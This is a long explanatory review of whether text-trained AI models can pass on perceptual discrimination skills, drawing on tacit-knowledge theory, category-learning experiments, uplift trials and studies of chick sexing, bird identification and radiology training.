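# Whether text-trained AI models can teach the perceptual skills that experts learn by apprenticeship

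## What it means to pass on a perceptual skill

A perceptual discrimination skill is the ability to tell similar things apart by looking, listening or touching. Radiologists, wine tasters, musicians and birdwatchers all have such skills. Most of them needed long practice, usually near someone who already had the skill, and many cannot say how they do it. AI models trained mainly on text can now write a fluent account of almost any such skill. Whether a person gains the skill by reading the account or discussing it with the model depends on what counts as passing a skill on.

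The Downy Woodpecker and the Hairy Woodpecker are common North American birds that visit garden feeders. They have nearly the same black and white plumage, and males of both species have a red patch on the back of the head. Beginners mix them up, but an experienced birdwatcher tells them apart at a glance.

People who grow cells in a laboratory judge by eye whether a culture is in good condition. Wakui, Matsumoto and colleagues (2017), in *Method for evaluation of human induced pluripotent stem cell quality*, had four specialists sort 900 microscope images of stem cells into poor, moderate and good. The specialists could name what they look for, such as prominent dark spots inside the nucleus and few gaps between cells. They agreed most on the poor images. Of the 259 images finally classed as moderate, one specialist had rated none as good and another had rated 80 as good. Sharing a vocabulary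 did not make the specialists' ratings agree, though they may have seen the same things and set different thresholds for "good".

Doctors who examine breasts by touch can put the signs of a suspicious lump into words. *Real-Time Vision-Based Stiffness Mapping* describes such lumps as hard and fixed, whereas healthy tissue is movable. But doctors cannot fully describe what they feel, in speech or in writing, which *Optical-Based Artificial Palpation Sensors for Lesion Characterization* lists as a drawback of manual examination. The paper offers an artificial touch sensor as a remedy.

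Each of these skills includes some tacit knowledge, which its holder uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. (The term goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and the sociologist Harry Collins later divided it into kinds.) Each also includes some nameable cues, which are visible or tangible differences that words or a simple drawing can point out to a beginner. The stem cell study suggests how the two fit together. One expert marked three nameable features by hand on every image, and a program using only those markings graded the images about as well as the specialists did. The list of features therefore left out little that mattered, but someone who could already see the features had to find them first.

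A novice is a person with little or no training in the skill under test, whatever else they may know. Experts differ from novices largely because of perceptual learning, a lasting improvement in picking out information through the senses, gained by exposure and practice. McGraw, Webb and Moore (2008), in *Introduction. Sensory learning*, quote the psychologist Eleanor Gibson, who defined it as "an increase in the ability to extract information from the environment". They also note that the expert and the beginner receive identical physical information. For example, an X-ray contains the same information whether a radiologist or a student looks at it. Psychologists call the exercises that aim at this improvement perceptual training, a usage explained in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*. The learning and the training need separate names because a person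 can complete the training without learning anything.

### What a master supplies

Besides explaining, a master teaches an apprentice in several other ways, such as choosing which cases to show. A good teacher notices which two specimens a student keeps confusing and lays them side by side. Jacoby, Massey and Kellman (2024), in *Adaptively triggered comparisons enhance perceptual category learning*, built a program that does this with faces. Students learned to name 22 strangers from varying photographs, and whenever a student had mixed up the same two people twice, the program showed both together and asked which was which. Students who got these comparisons learned more for the effort they put in than students who did not.

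A master also corrects learners immediately and points to what they should see. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that included both. People with no medical training looked at two chest X-rays and clicked on the one they thought contained a tumour. A red frame immediately marked the correct image. They then clicked where they thought the tumour was, and a second frame marked its true position. Like a teacher pointing at the film, the second frame showed learners where to look as well as whether they were right.

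According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, radiologists who specialise in one area are more accurate, probably because of the number of cases they see and the prompt feedback they get from close colleagues.

To teach a skill of touch, the master has to supervise the student's handling. Students of manual diagnosis often practise on each other, with too few teachers to tell each student whether they are feeling the right thing. *The virtual haptic back* describes a simulator built to make up for this shortage. *Breast Health Training Program for Traditional Healers* reports on a course in Tanzania in which a specialist surgeon individually guided each healer in practising breast examination on an artificial breast.

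In the experiments with faces and X-rays, software chose the cases, corrected the learners and pointed out what to look at. The master therefore does not have to be human, at least for pictures on a screen. But the software needed a set of images with known answers, which a written description does not contain.

### Describing, teaching and judging

An AI model might help a novice with a perceptual skill in three ways. If a beginner wants to know which of two woodpecker species is at her feeder, the model could describe how the species differ, teach her to tell them apart on her own, or identify the bird for her.

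Describing the difference between Downy and Hairy Woodpeckers means stating the rule. Bird Academy, a teaching site for birdwatchers, gives it in a short table. The Downy's bill is shorter than its head, while the Hairy's is about as long as its head. The Downy measures about 6.5 inches and the Hairy about 9.25. A text-trained model can produce the same description on request. The description is correct and useful, and a beginner can repeat it a minute later.

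The marks that separate Hairy from Downy Woodpeckers are harder to use than to list. Project FeederWatch's *Tricky Bird ID* says overall size is a reliable mark but difficult to judge in the field. Some of the project's participants measured their feeders so they could compare the bird with them, and one marked lengths on a peanut feeder. A tail with a completely white underside means a Hairy, but some Hairys have black bars there, as Downys do, so bars don't distinguish the two. Audubon's *How to Tell a Hairy Woodpecker From a Downy Woodpecker* says the three-inch difference in size can be hard to spot across a yard at first but gets easier with practice.

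Teaching has to bring about that change. Bird Academy offers a quiz below its table, with new pairs of photographs each time the learner plays. An AI model that taught would do something similar. It would show the beginner birds, let her answer, correct her, and return to the pairs she gets wrong until she could name a woodpecker without consulting a guide.

Judging skips all this. Merlin, an app from the Cornell Lab, takes a photograph and returns a list of suggested species. Behind the same feature on eBird, a site where birdwatchers file their sightings, a model trained on millions of photographs draws a box around every bird it finds in a picture and gives each box a species and a score. The beginner gets her answer, and she may know no more about bills than she did before. (This kind of model learned from labelled photographs, so it is no example of what text can do, but a general-purpose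 model that accepts images can play the same part.)

Describing, judging and teaching can overlap. When a cue is as plain as the length of a bird's bill, some people may need only a description to learn to see it. Judging can also teach. The Cornell Lab says that naming a bird the user has just photographed is educational, and it may well be if the user guesses first, because the app's answer can then correct the guess. Finding out how large either effect is would take an experiment with the right test.

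### Which test shows which outcome

A quiz on the description tests knowledge. If the beginner can say which woodpecker has the longer bill, she has learned that fact from the description, but her answer doesn't show whether she could identify a bird forty feet away, facing a tree.

Aided performance is how well a person does while the AI is helping, whether or not they learn anything. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it in which 342 members of the public each sorted ten photographs of two sparrow species. One group had no help and got 73% right. A second group saw an AI program's verdict on each bird and got 79%, a difference that could be chance. Two further groups also saw which of six named features, such as a striped chest, the program had detected, and they got 82% and 83%. The program was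 right on eight of every ten birds.

Named features seem to have helped people use the program, but the experiment could not show whether anyone got better at identifying sparrows. The researchers gave no feedback, partly to limit learning, and did not test people later without the program. The scores therefore measure how well person and program did together. In the group that could correct the program's list of features, people got 89% right when the program's answer was right and 60% when it was wrong, so a good part of their success came from the program.

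People who practise with an AI's help can perform better during practice but worse afterwards than if they had never had it. Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students free use of the AI model GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these students' practice scores rose by 48%, but that in a later exam without the AI they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version of the tutor with more guidance built in largely removed the harm. These percentages should not be applied to bird identification, which is a different kind of skill from mathematics. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, complain that much research on AI in education conflates performance gains with learning, which they define as being able to retain a skill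 and transfer it independently.

The test that fits this definition is whether learners can judge new cases without the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) explains the logic of this test for fact-checking, and its three requirements apply to bird identification with little change.

The first requirement is that the person must not have access to the AI or anything that does the same job. This doesn't settle which other aids the person may use. A birdwatcher can be tested without AI either with a printed guide or with no aids. These tests measure different abilities, so researchers have to report which one they used.

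Trattner's second requirement is new cases, because a learner who has seen a photograph ten times may have memorised it. In perceptual learning, improvement on simple patterns, such as the tilt of a line, often fails to extend beyond the patterns practised. Sha and colleagues point to an earlier study of breast X-rays in which people improved over four days of practice. The study tested them on the same 60 images throughout, so they may have learned those images rather than how to find signs of disease. Sha and colleagues held some X-rays back from practice in their own experiment. Their novices began no better than guessing and improved on the unseen images as well, though they stayed far from perfect.

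The last requirement is a delayed test, because an effect that is gone by the following week is not a skill. Jacoby and colleagues tested their students right after the lesson and again a week later. For each face, the researchers kept one photograph out of the lesson and used it in both tests, so the students had already seen it once by the second test.

Trattner also asks what the AI tutor is being compared with. A beginner who spends an hour with the tutor may do better than one who spends it on something unrelated, and still do worse than one who spends it practising with a field guide. Comparing the tutor with an unrelated activity can show whether it taught anything, but showing whether it was a good use of the hour requires a comparison with something like the field guide. A person may also learn a good deal and still do better with the app switched on, so a gap between aided and unaided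 scores does not prove that they learned nothing.

A person can pass an unaided test either by measuring every bill against every head or by recognizing a Hairy at a glance. The speed of the answer hints at which method they used, and Jacoby and colleagues required answers within five seconds before they counted a face as learned. But a correct answer on a new bird, without help, is enough to show that the skill has passed to the learner.

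### Text-trained models and uplift

A text-trained model is an AI model whose knowledge comes mainly from written text, even if it also accepts images. The leading models of 2026 accept images, so they are also multimodal, meaning that they take in pictures, video or sound as well as text. The evidence that text predominates comes from published research, not from the training data of the strongest commercial models. In the training runs of *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), image data made up about 24% of all tokens, the small units into which developers cut a model's input. *More Than Seeing* (2026) used 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of images with their surrounding text. Google's Gemma 3 models learned from web documents, code, mathematics and images, according to *T5Gemma 2* (2025). None of these mixtures includes recordings of touch, such as how a lump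 feels under the fingers. Larger companies may mix their data differently, so it is only a reasonable inference that their models also learn mainly from text.

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some researchers use the word for any improvement in human performance, while others use it with dangerous capabilities in mind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, describes the usual design, in which one group gets an AI model and the other gets only basic internet access. It also says that researchers who study "novices" should state how they decided who was one. Trials with novices in real laboratories, such as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026),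 follow this design.

In such a trial, participants in the AI group can use the model while they work, so uplift normally measures how much the model improves their performance while they are using it. Uplift can be large even if nobody has learned anything.

Forecasters have reason to care whether a model can teach a perceptual skill, only make the judgements itself, or only describe the skill. In a clinic with no specialist, staff who have learned the skill from a model keep it when the connection fails and can teach it to others. If the model can only judge, the benefit lasts as long as the clinic has access and depends on the model's accuracy. If it can only describe, the clinic still needs the specialist. The same distinction matters for forecasts of misuse. If a model can only describe, a lack of practised skill remains an obstacle to a harmful project. If it can judge, limits on who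 may use it still have some effect, but they can't take away a skill that a person has already learned. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that vision, video and voice will matter most in an AI assistant for people with little skill. It calls for studies to record how participants use the system, for the sake of its good uses as much as its risks.

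## What theory says words can and cannot carry

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, began his case for apprenticeship with ordinary skills. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote that he could say he knew how to ride a bicycle but could not tell anyone how he kept his balance. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) gives the example of recognizing a face. People can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers but usually cannot say how.

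Polanyi answered the objection that people can pass on their knowledge of a face if they are given the right means. Police forces had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could put together a fair likeness. He replied that the witness still has to match the nose she remembers to one in the collection, and she cannot say how she does that. The graders of stem cells could name features, but they likewise still had to recognise them.

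His explanation distinguishes what people attend to from what they only rely on. A person who recognises a face attends to the face and relies on the nose and mouth without attending to them. Polanyi held that people can say what they attend to but are uncertain or entirely ignorant of what they only rely on. His *Logic of Tacit Inference* applies the same account to science, claiming that a scientist's ability to see patterns in nature differs from ordinary perception only in the shapes it can put together.

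The best-known example is in Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A medical student stands in a darkened room while a radiologist comments on the X-ray shadows of a patient's chest. The student sees the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and the experts seem to be making things up. After some weeks of listening and looking at new cases, he begins to forget the ribs and see the lungs. Eventually he makes out scars and signs of disease, and most of the comments make sense to him. He had heard such comments since the first day, but he could not use them until he could see what they referred to. The story is an illustration, not an experiment, and it cannot show how much the words or the pictures contributed because the student gets both together.

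Polanyi called this sort of ability connoisseurship and thought that people pass it on by example rather than precept. He argued that a doctor who cannot recognise a certain heart sound gains nothing from reading about the diseases in which it occurs. The doctor has to listen to patients known to have the sound alongside patients known not to, until he can tell them apart to an expert's satisfaction. According to Times Higher Education, Polanyi concluded that an art nobody practises for a generation may be lost for good. In *Michael Polanyi and the Philosophy of Medicine*, Gelwick retells a story from a talk Polanyi gave in 1960. A psychiatrist showed his students a patient having a fit, and they argued over whether it was epileptic. He told them that it was, but that he could not explain how to recognise one and they would have to learn by continued experience.

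Polanyi still saw some use for words. He called a craft's sayings "maxims", meaning rules whose correct application is itself part of the art. He thought they help people who already have some grasp of the practice. If he was right, a written guide should help an intermediate birdwatcher more than a beginner.

The master also has a smaller role in Polanyi's heart-sound lesson than one might expect. The student needs cases with known answers, a chance to compare them, and a test. Polanyi believed that apprentices pick up rules that even the master does not know he follows. When the skill is telling things apart, the master's answers to the cases will already reflect some of those rules, so the student could learn them from the cases and answers without ever meeting him.

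### Where rules run out

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, and his brother Stuart described five stages of learning a skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver follows rules about things anyone can recognise, such as changing into second gear when the speedometer needle reaches 10. An advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine, changing up when it is racing and down when it is straining. Words become inadequate at this second stage, because a few examples convey the sound of a racing engine better than any list of features.

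The later stages concern what to do with such perceptions. Competent drivers notice more than they can handle, so they choose a goal and attend to what bears on it. Proficient drivers see at once that they are taking a bend too fast but still have to decide how to respond, while experts slow down without deliberating. The brothers denied that experts are applying the beginner's rules very quickly. On their account, a text can start a novice off properly but cannot take her much further.

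Dreyfus also thought that machines could not do what experts do, but he was wrong about chess, an important case. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls Dreyfus's prediction that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster. Collins partly defends him, because the machines that won calculated further ahead rather than seeing the board as a grandmaster does. A machine can therefore match an expert's judgement without passing through the human stages, but this does not settle whether it can lead a person through them.

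### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unsaid. He developed the idea largely by watching scientists, and analysts of weapons programmes have also used it.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been. The people who have it may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that others lack it. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early type of gas laser. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood a heavy component on the bench, and their lasers failed because the wire to it was too long. Scientists in touch with a group that had a working laser copied its layout, which kept the wire short. Some of them may not have known why this mattered, and the explanation appeared in writing only later.

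A text-trained model should be able to pass on relational knowledge once somebody has written it down. In a perceptual skill, such knowledge would be a nameable cue that experts use but have not yet published. Collins and Thorne expect that there will always be unpublished knowledge of this kind, because new practices begin in conversation among people who work together.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, including the brain. The standard example is riding a bicycle, although its rule can be put into words. Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of imbalance, the cyclist must steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curve should be a quarter as sharp. Nobody learns to ride from this rule. Collins argued that this is only because people think too slowly, and that they could follow the rule if their brains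 ran far faster or if bicycles fell over far more slowly.

If so, the learner will still have to practise, even with a perfect statement of the rule from a model. Most perceptual discrimination skills seem to be at least partly of this kind, since the learner has to come to see, hear or feel differently.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community. Balancing on a bicycle relies on somatic knowledge, but riding in traffic also takes a sense of what local drivers expect. Collins once sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of the physicists called it professionally done, but they all chose to ignore it. Their reasons included its style, the obscurity of the journal and its resemblance to an outdated kind of anti-relativity paper.

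Collins and Thorne say that scientists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small groups of experts, and that language models have no access to this talk. They concede that a model might happen to arrive at similar criteria from statistical patterns in scientists' writing. On this account, a model should be least reliable where the right judgement depends on experts' current understanding, which they share by talking. The stem cell specialists' thresholds may be an example, because a newcomer to a laboratory could learn from colleagues how strict to be about "good", while a model trained only on the published criteria would have to guess.

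### Talking like an expert

Some people can discuss a practice as its practitioners do without being able to carry it out, an ability Collins named interactional expertise. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) argued that although a community's language depends on its members' bodies, an individual can learn that language without having the same kind of body. He tests for this ability with an "Imitation Game", in which a judge from the group questions a genuine member and an impostor and tries to tell which is which. After long immersion among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins twice passed as one of them.

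In an experiment that Collins and three colleagues published in 2006, colour-blind participants pretended to see colours normally, and the judges mostly failed to identify them. These participants had spent their lives among people who talk about colour. People without perfect pitch, who had not grown up around talk of it, did much worse when they pretended to have it.

The colour-blind participants had learned to talk about red and green from a lifetime of conversation, without gaining the ability to tell the colours apart. A person can therefore speak fluently about a perceptual difference without being able to perceive it at all. But colour blindness is a fault in the eye that teaching cannot repair, whereas a beginner who confuses two woodpeckers has working eyes, so the experiment doesn't show how far words could help her.

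Collins's view of language models follows from the same idea. He holds that in some senses "language contains practice", so a machine immersed in language might learn to talk fluently about a craft without having hands or eyes. In 2024 he wrote that such models came closer to human socialisation than any earlier AI had. He thought their weakness was that all their socialisation came from the internet and none from living in a society. He and Thorne can imagine a model learning by listening to a community of experts, though they think it would also need something like a structured apprenticeship in the wider field.

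*More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (Collins, Thorne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same circle, bears more directly on tutoring. It lists 13 kinds of failure and traces them mainly to where the models get their information. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), the researchers describe a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not there is a reliable basis for an answer. This would be a serious fault in a tutor. A good teacher who cannot tell two specimens apart admits it, because a student whose teacher bluffs may learn to look for a difference that is not there. The researchers illustrate each failure with an example, but only tests can show how often models describe what things look like without a reliable basis.

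Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if one internal structure is responsible for all the behaviour that fits the rule. A model might have this kind of knowledge and still be no better than the psychiatrist at passing it on.

### Categories that resist a rule

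The psychiatrist's inability to put his skill into words may prove less than Polanyi thought. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, points out that nobody can say how they recognise everyday objects and substances either, yet everyone learns to recognise them without trouble. He attributes this to inbuilt tendencies to attend to the right cues, which people have for some categories but not for others, such as the sex of a day-old chick. Where the tendency is missing, something else has to direct the learner's attention. A well-chosen sentence might do that if it can pick out the relevant difference.

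Psychologists have invented categories to study when people can put the rule for sorting things into words. F. Gregory Ashby, W. Todd Maddox and their colleagues distinguish two types. In a rule-based category, a person can state the rule and apply it, usually by attending to one dimension at a time. In an information-integration category, a person has to combine two or more dimensions before deciding, in a way that is hard or impossible to put into words.

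Suppose a learner sees discs with stripes that are between 0 and 9 millimetres wide and tilted between 0 and 90 degrees. In the rule-based version, a disc belongs to group A if its stripes are narrower than 4.5 millimetres. In the information-integration version, it belongs to group A if its tilt in degrees is more than ten times its stripe width in millimetres.

| Stripe width | Tilt | Ten times the width | Group by width alone | Group by width and tilt combined |
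|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 50° | 30 | A | A |
| 3 mm | 20° | 30 | A | B |
| 7 mm | 80° | 70 | B | A |
| 7 mm | 50° | 70 | B | B |

In the combined version, neither stripe width nor tilt alone determines a disc's group. Discs with 3-millimetre stripes fall in both groups, and so do discs tilted at 50 degrees. If the discs are spread evenly over both ranges, a learner who sorts them by width alone will be right 75% of the time. Among discs with stripes under 4.5 millimetres, the tilt needed for group A averages 22.5 degrees, so on average three quarters of the possible tilts put a disc in group A. For wider discs, the same proportion falls in the other group. To do better than 75%, the learner has to combine width and tilt.

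The combined rule fits on one line, but following it takes a ruler and a protractor, because nobody can see that a disc is "more tilted than it is wide". Polanyi's formula for the bicycle has the same problem. The rule for the Downy Woodpecker also relates two measurements, the bill and the head, but a beginner can compare them by eye because both are lengths and they are next to each other.

Ashby, Maddox and their colleagues found that teaching methods affect how people learn the two types of category differently. Without feedback, people used one-dimensional rules even when the categories required combining dimensions. Delaying feedback by a few seconds hurt learning of information-integration categories but not rule-based ones. Showing people the correct label before each picture, instead of correcting their guesses afterward, also hurt information-integration learning more. They concluded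 that the brain has two learning systems. One uses working memory to test rules that people can put into words. The other gradually links what a person sees to a response, and needs a quick signal that the response was right.

Other psychologists, including Robert Nosofsky and Ben Newell, doubt that there are two systems and have argued that the experiments compared an easy task with a hard one. In 2014 J. David Smith and colleagues withheld feedback until the end of each block of six trials. People stopped learning the information-integration categories but still learned the rule-based ones. Mike Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky replied in 2019 with a rule-based task that involved two dimensions instead of one, and found that delayed feedback harmed learning there too. They interpret this to mean that delayed feedback harms learning whenever people have a lot to keep in mind.

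If there are two learning systems, a verbal hint about the striped discs engages the wrong one and could keep the learner trying rules that cannot work. If there is only one, the obstacle is complexity, which a clearer description or a side-by-side display might reduce. Neither side has shown that people can learn to classify the striped discs from a description alone. Real specimens, unlike the discs, have many named parts, so a description can refer to more of what the learner sees.

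### What an instruction could start

Telling someone where to look is different from changing what she sees. The review *Perceptual Learning* (Goldstone, 1998) groups the ways experience changes perception into four mechanisms.

Attention weighting means giving more attention to the features that matter and less to those that don't. In one of Goldstone's experiments, people learned to sort squares into two groups by one dimension while another was irrelevant. Afterwards they were better at noticing small differences along the relevant dimension, especially near the boundary between the groups. This is the mechanism that an instruction could most plausibly start. From "Compare the bill with the head," a beginner learns what to attend to, and perhaps what to ignore, but she would still need practice to get better at seeing differences in bill length.

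A person learns by imprinting when she develops detectors shaped by particular things she has seen, or by parts of them. Doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when it resembles a case they have met before, even if the resemblance has nothing to do with the disease. People do better with familiar items even when they know a simple rule that sorts every item correctly. A description doesn't show the learner any instances, so it can hardly start imprinting, though a model that displays photographs could.

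Differentiation is learning to tell apart things that one previously could not. Japanese speakers, whose language does not distinguish "r" from "l", learned to hear the difference by practising on natural words spoken by many people, with immediate correction. Vocabulary alone may not help much. In one study, tasting experience improved people's ability to tell beers apart, but more experience with flavour terms did not. Words could still help to organise the practice. In a computer simulation of how children learn to separate colour from shape, comparisons such as "this red square and this red triangle have the same color" helped greatly, but they were presented together with the objects being compared.

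Unitization joins several parts into a single unit that a person detects all at once. In one experiment, people searched for a figure they could distinguish from the others only by a combination of three line segments, and they kept getting faster over 20 sessions. An instructor could list the three segments on the first day, but the listener would then have to check them one by one. Birders probably learn to identify a Hairy Woodpecker at a glance through this kind of repetition.

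Goldstone called it an open question whether reading brief instructions can change perception itself. He was referring to students who sorted photographs of chicks nearly as well as experts after reading a single page. One interpretation is that they could already see the shapes, and the page only told them which shape went with which sex. Whether the page changed their perception may make little difference to how they do on an unaided test. A beginner who can already see bills and heads needs only to learn which comparison to make. But reading about a feature does not help a beginner who cannot yet see it, like the medical student who could not see the lungs.

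### Four answers

These theories leave four possible answers to what a text-trained model can do for a novice. Each of the first three could be right about some skills but not others.

One answer, the psychiatrist's, is that words never suffice. If so, novices who had only read about a difference would do no better than chance on new cases, however well a model had explained it. A single skill that novices reliably learned by reading alone would refute this as a general claim.

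Another view is that words suffice wherever there is a cue that can be named. Horsey's account and Goldstone's idea of attention weighting both suggest this. If so, one good sentence about a plain cue should improve novices' performance sharply, but a verbal explanation should barely help them with something like the striped discs. How much a model could teach would depend on how many skills have such a cue and whether anyone has written it down.

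Another possibility is that the teacher mainly chooses examples and gives feedback, and that a machine can do both. Polanyi's heart-sound lesson fits this view surprisingly well. If this view is right, software with a good stock of cases should teach about as well as a master, and explanations should add little. A model trained only on text would still need someone to supply the cases.

The last answer is that it hardly matters whether the skill transfers to people if a machine can make the judgments for them. Someone who can photograph a bird and read its name may never need to tell a Hairy Woodpecker from a Downy. This could be true even if Polanyi was right about everything else. It depends on whether the machine is accurate, available and able to sense the thing in question, since a camera cannot feel a lump, for example.

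## Experiments on teaching people to see by instruction and by practice

The page that taught students to sort photographs of chicks comes from *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987), a study of a skill that was supposed to take years to learn. Egg producers have no use for male chicks and want to remove them within hours of hatching, about a month before the birds show outward signs of their sex. Biederman and Shiffrar trace the method to Japan in the late 1920s. A sexer opens the chick's vent and examines a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour, look at each for about half a second, and are right more than 98% of the time.

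The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to tell male chicks from female ones in a published set of 18 pictures, nine of each sex. He failed, as did nearly all the colleagues he asked. Then he and Margaret Shiffrar met Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched him work and asked him to circle the part that mattered on each picture. Once they knew where to look, they could see that the male's genital bead bulges outwards, while the female's is flat or hollow. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this difference distinguishes the sexes.

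### A minute with an instruction sheet

Thirty-six students and staff at two universities, none with any experience of chicks, judged the sex in all 18 pictures without learning which answers were right. Those at one university then spent about a minute reading a sheet of instructions to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between the ends of the lobes or slightly above them. A male would look "round and fullish like a ball or watermelon" there, and a female would look either flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Small drawings showed each shape. The readers then turned the sheet over and judged the same pictures in a new order. People at the other university took the test twice without the sheet.

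Novices averaged 60.5% on the first attempt, and those who read the sheet averaged 84% on the second. Those without it fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so a second attempt alone did not help. Five professionals who averaged 24 years in the job scored 72%.

Biederman and Shiffrar cared more about which pictures people got wrong. The correlation between novices' and professionals' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards, when the two groups found mostly the same pictures hard. This suggests that the novices had started to use the cue the professionals use. The 0.82 was higher than the correlation between two halves of the professional group, which was 0.57, but there were only five professionals, and averages over two or three people are unreliable.

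### What the chick pictures leave out

The professionals' score of 72% was lower than their accuracy at work, partly because the pictures came from articles published in 1940 and 1941 to illustrate rare and difficult types, and the test counted every type equally. The same articles gave the frequency of each type among 10,000 chicks. Two of the nine male types made up 64% of males, and two of the nine female types made up 57% of females. These four types were 22% of the test but would be about 61% of the chicks in a hatchery, and the professionals never got them wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar recalculated the scores to reflect how common each type would be in a hatchery.

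| Group | Every picture counts equally | Weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The weighting explains about half of the professionals' shortfall. Biederman and Shiffrar guessed that the rest came from using still pictures. With a live chick, a sexer who is unsure can press harder and softer and watch the bead change shape. In one of the female pictures, the camera angle made a hollow bead look raised, and all five professionals called it male. None of them remembered seeing a picture of this part of a chick before, so the novices beat them at a task they do not normally do. Biederman and Shiffrar thought their trainees were highly unlikely to match professionals on the job straight away, because the job also takes skilled hands.

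The test has other weaknesses as evidence of a lasting skill. The novices took it immediately after the instruction, and the researchers assigned them to groups by university rather than at random. The novices saw the same 18 pictures both times, though they could not have memorised the answers because nobody had told them any. Biederman and Shiffrar had worked out the rule by studying those pictures, so it was bound to fit them well, and they did not try it on others. A few of the sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", which gives some reassurance that the rule applies beyond those pictures.

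Still, a minute's instruction gave beginners most of what they needed to sort difficult pictures without help. This refutes the psychiatrist's view, at least as a claim about all perceptual skills. The sheet combined words with drawings, so the experiment cannot show whether the words would have worked alone. Carlson knew where to look, but two outsiders had to find the cue and produce the sheet using his circled pictures. In Collins's terms, the shape of the bead was relational tacit knowledge, which could be written down but mostly had not been.

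It is uncertain whether the trade already taught the cue. None of the five professionals recalled seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sexing live birds while experts checked their work. But Horsey writes that instructors point out the cues and discuss confusing examples. Schools may have differed, and the professionals, four of them retired, were remembering lessons from decades earlier.

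### Learning from cases and corrections

Other experiments have trained people without explaining any cue. In *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise*, Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg (2005) had college students look at owls and wading birds equally often over a week. Each student learned to name ten species in one family, such as the eastern screech owl, but only had to identify birds in the other family as "owl" or "wading bird". The program corrected mistakes without explaining how the species differ.

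Before and after the training, students saw pairs of photographs, each for 0.15 seconds, and decided whether the two birds belonged to the same species. The researchers scored them with d′, which measures how well people distinguish pairs of different species from pairs of the same species, where zero means guessing. On the training photographs, the average d′ rose from 1.87 to 4.13 for the family that students had learned by species, but only from 1.66 to 2.21 for the other family.

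| Photographs in the final test | Family learned by species | Family learned only as "owl" or "wading bird" |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the practised wading birds | 2.37 | 1.85 |
| New photographs of the practised owls | 2.81 | 1.85 |
| New species of wading birds | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| New species of owls | 1.90 | 1.67 |

Having to name the species clearly mattered, since students had seen both families equally often. The benefit extended to new photographs and to new species of wading birds, although the difference for new owl species could be chance. But the benefit was much smaller than on the training photographs, so students had partly learned the particular pictures. The results also leave out seven of the original 28 students, who could not learn the first six species from correction alone on the first day.

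Kellman, who helped build the face-naming program, has worked with Krasne and others on similar software for medicine, which they call perceptual and adaptive learning modules. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes the modules as not relying on explicit instruction. *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (2023) explains how one works for images of diseased tissue. The learner labels each image as one of four diseases or "normal". After each answer, the program selects what to show next based on the learner's speed and accuracy and how long ago each category last appeared. At least three other images come between any two from the same category. The program drops a category once the learner has identified it correctly three times in a row, each within a time limit.

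Salava and Salmela (2022), in *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching*, gave 39 Finnish medical students modules on skin diseases before, during and at the end of a course. Their diagnoses became significantly more accurate, but the students were also attending the course, so the improvement can't be credited to the modules alone. Specialists who commented on a training tool for judging cells, described in *Supporting the Learning of Visual Perception Skills in Cytology* (2026), wanted explanations included so that students could find out why a region is one type and not another.

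In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) trained pigeons, without any explanation, to classify slides of breast tissue as benign or malignant by pecking one of two coloured buttons. A correct peck earned food. After a wrong one, the bird saw the same slide again until it chose correctly. With 144 trials a day, accuracy on the first set of slides rose from chance (50%) to 85% in 15 days. When the researchers showed the birds new slides and gave them food whatever they chose, the birds got 85% right, compared with 87% on familiar slides.

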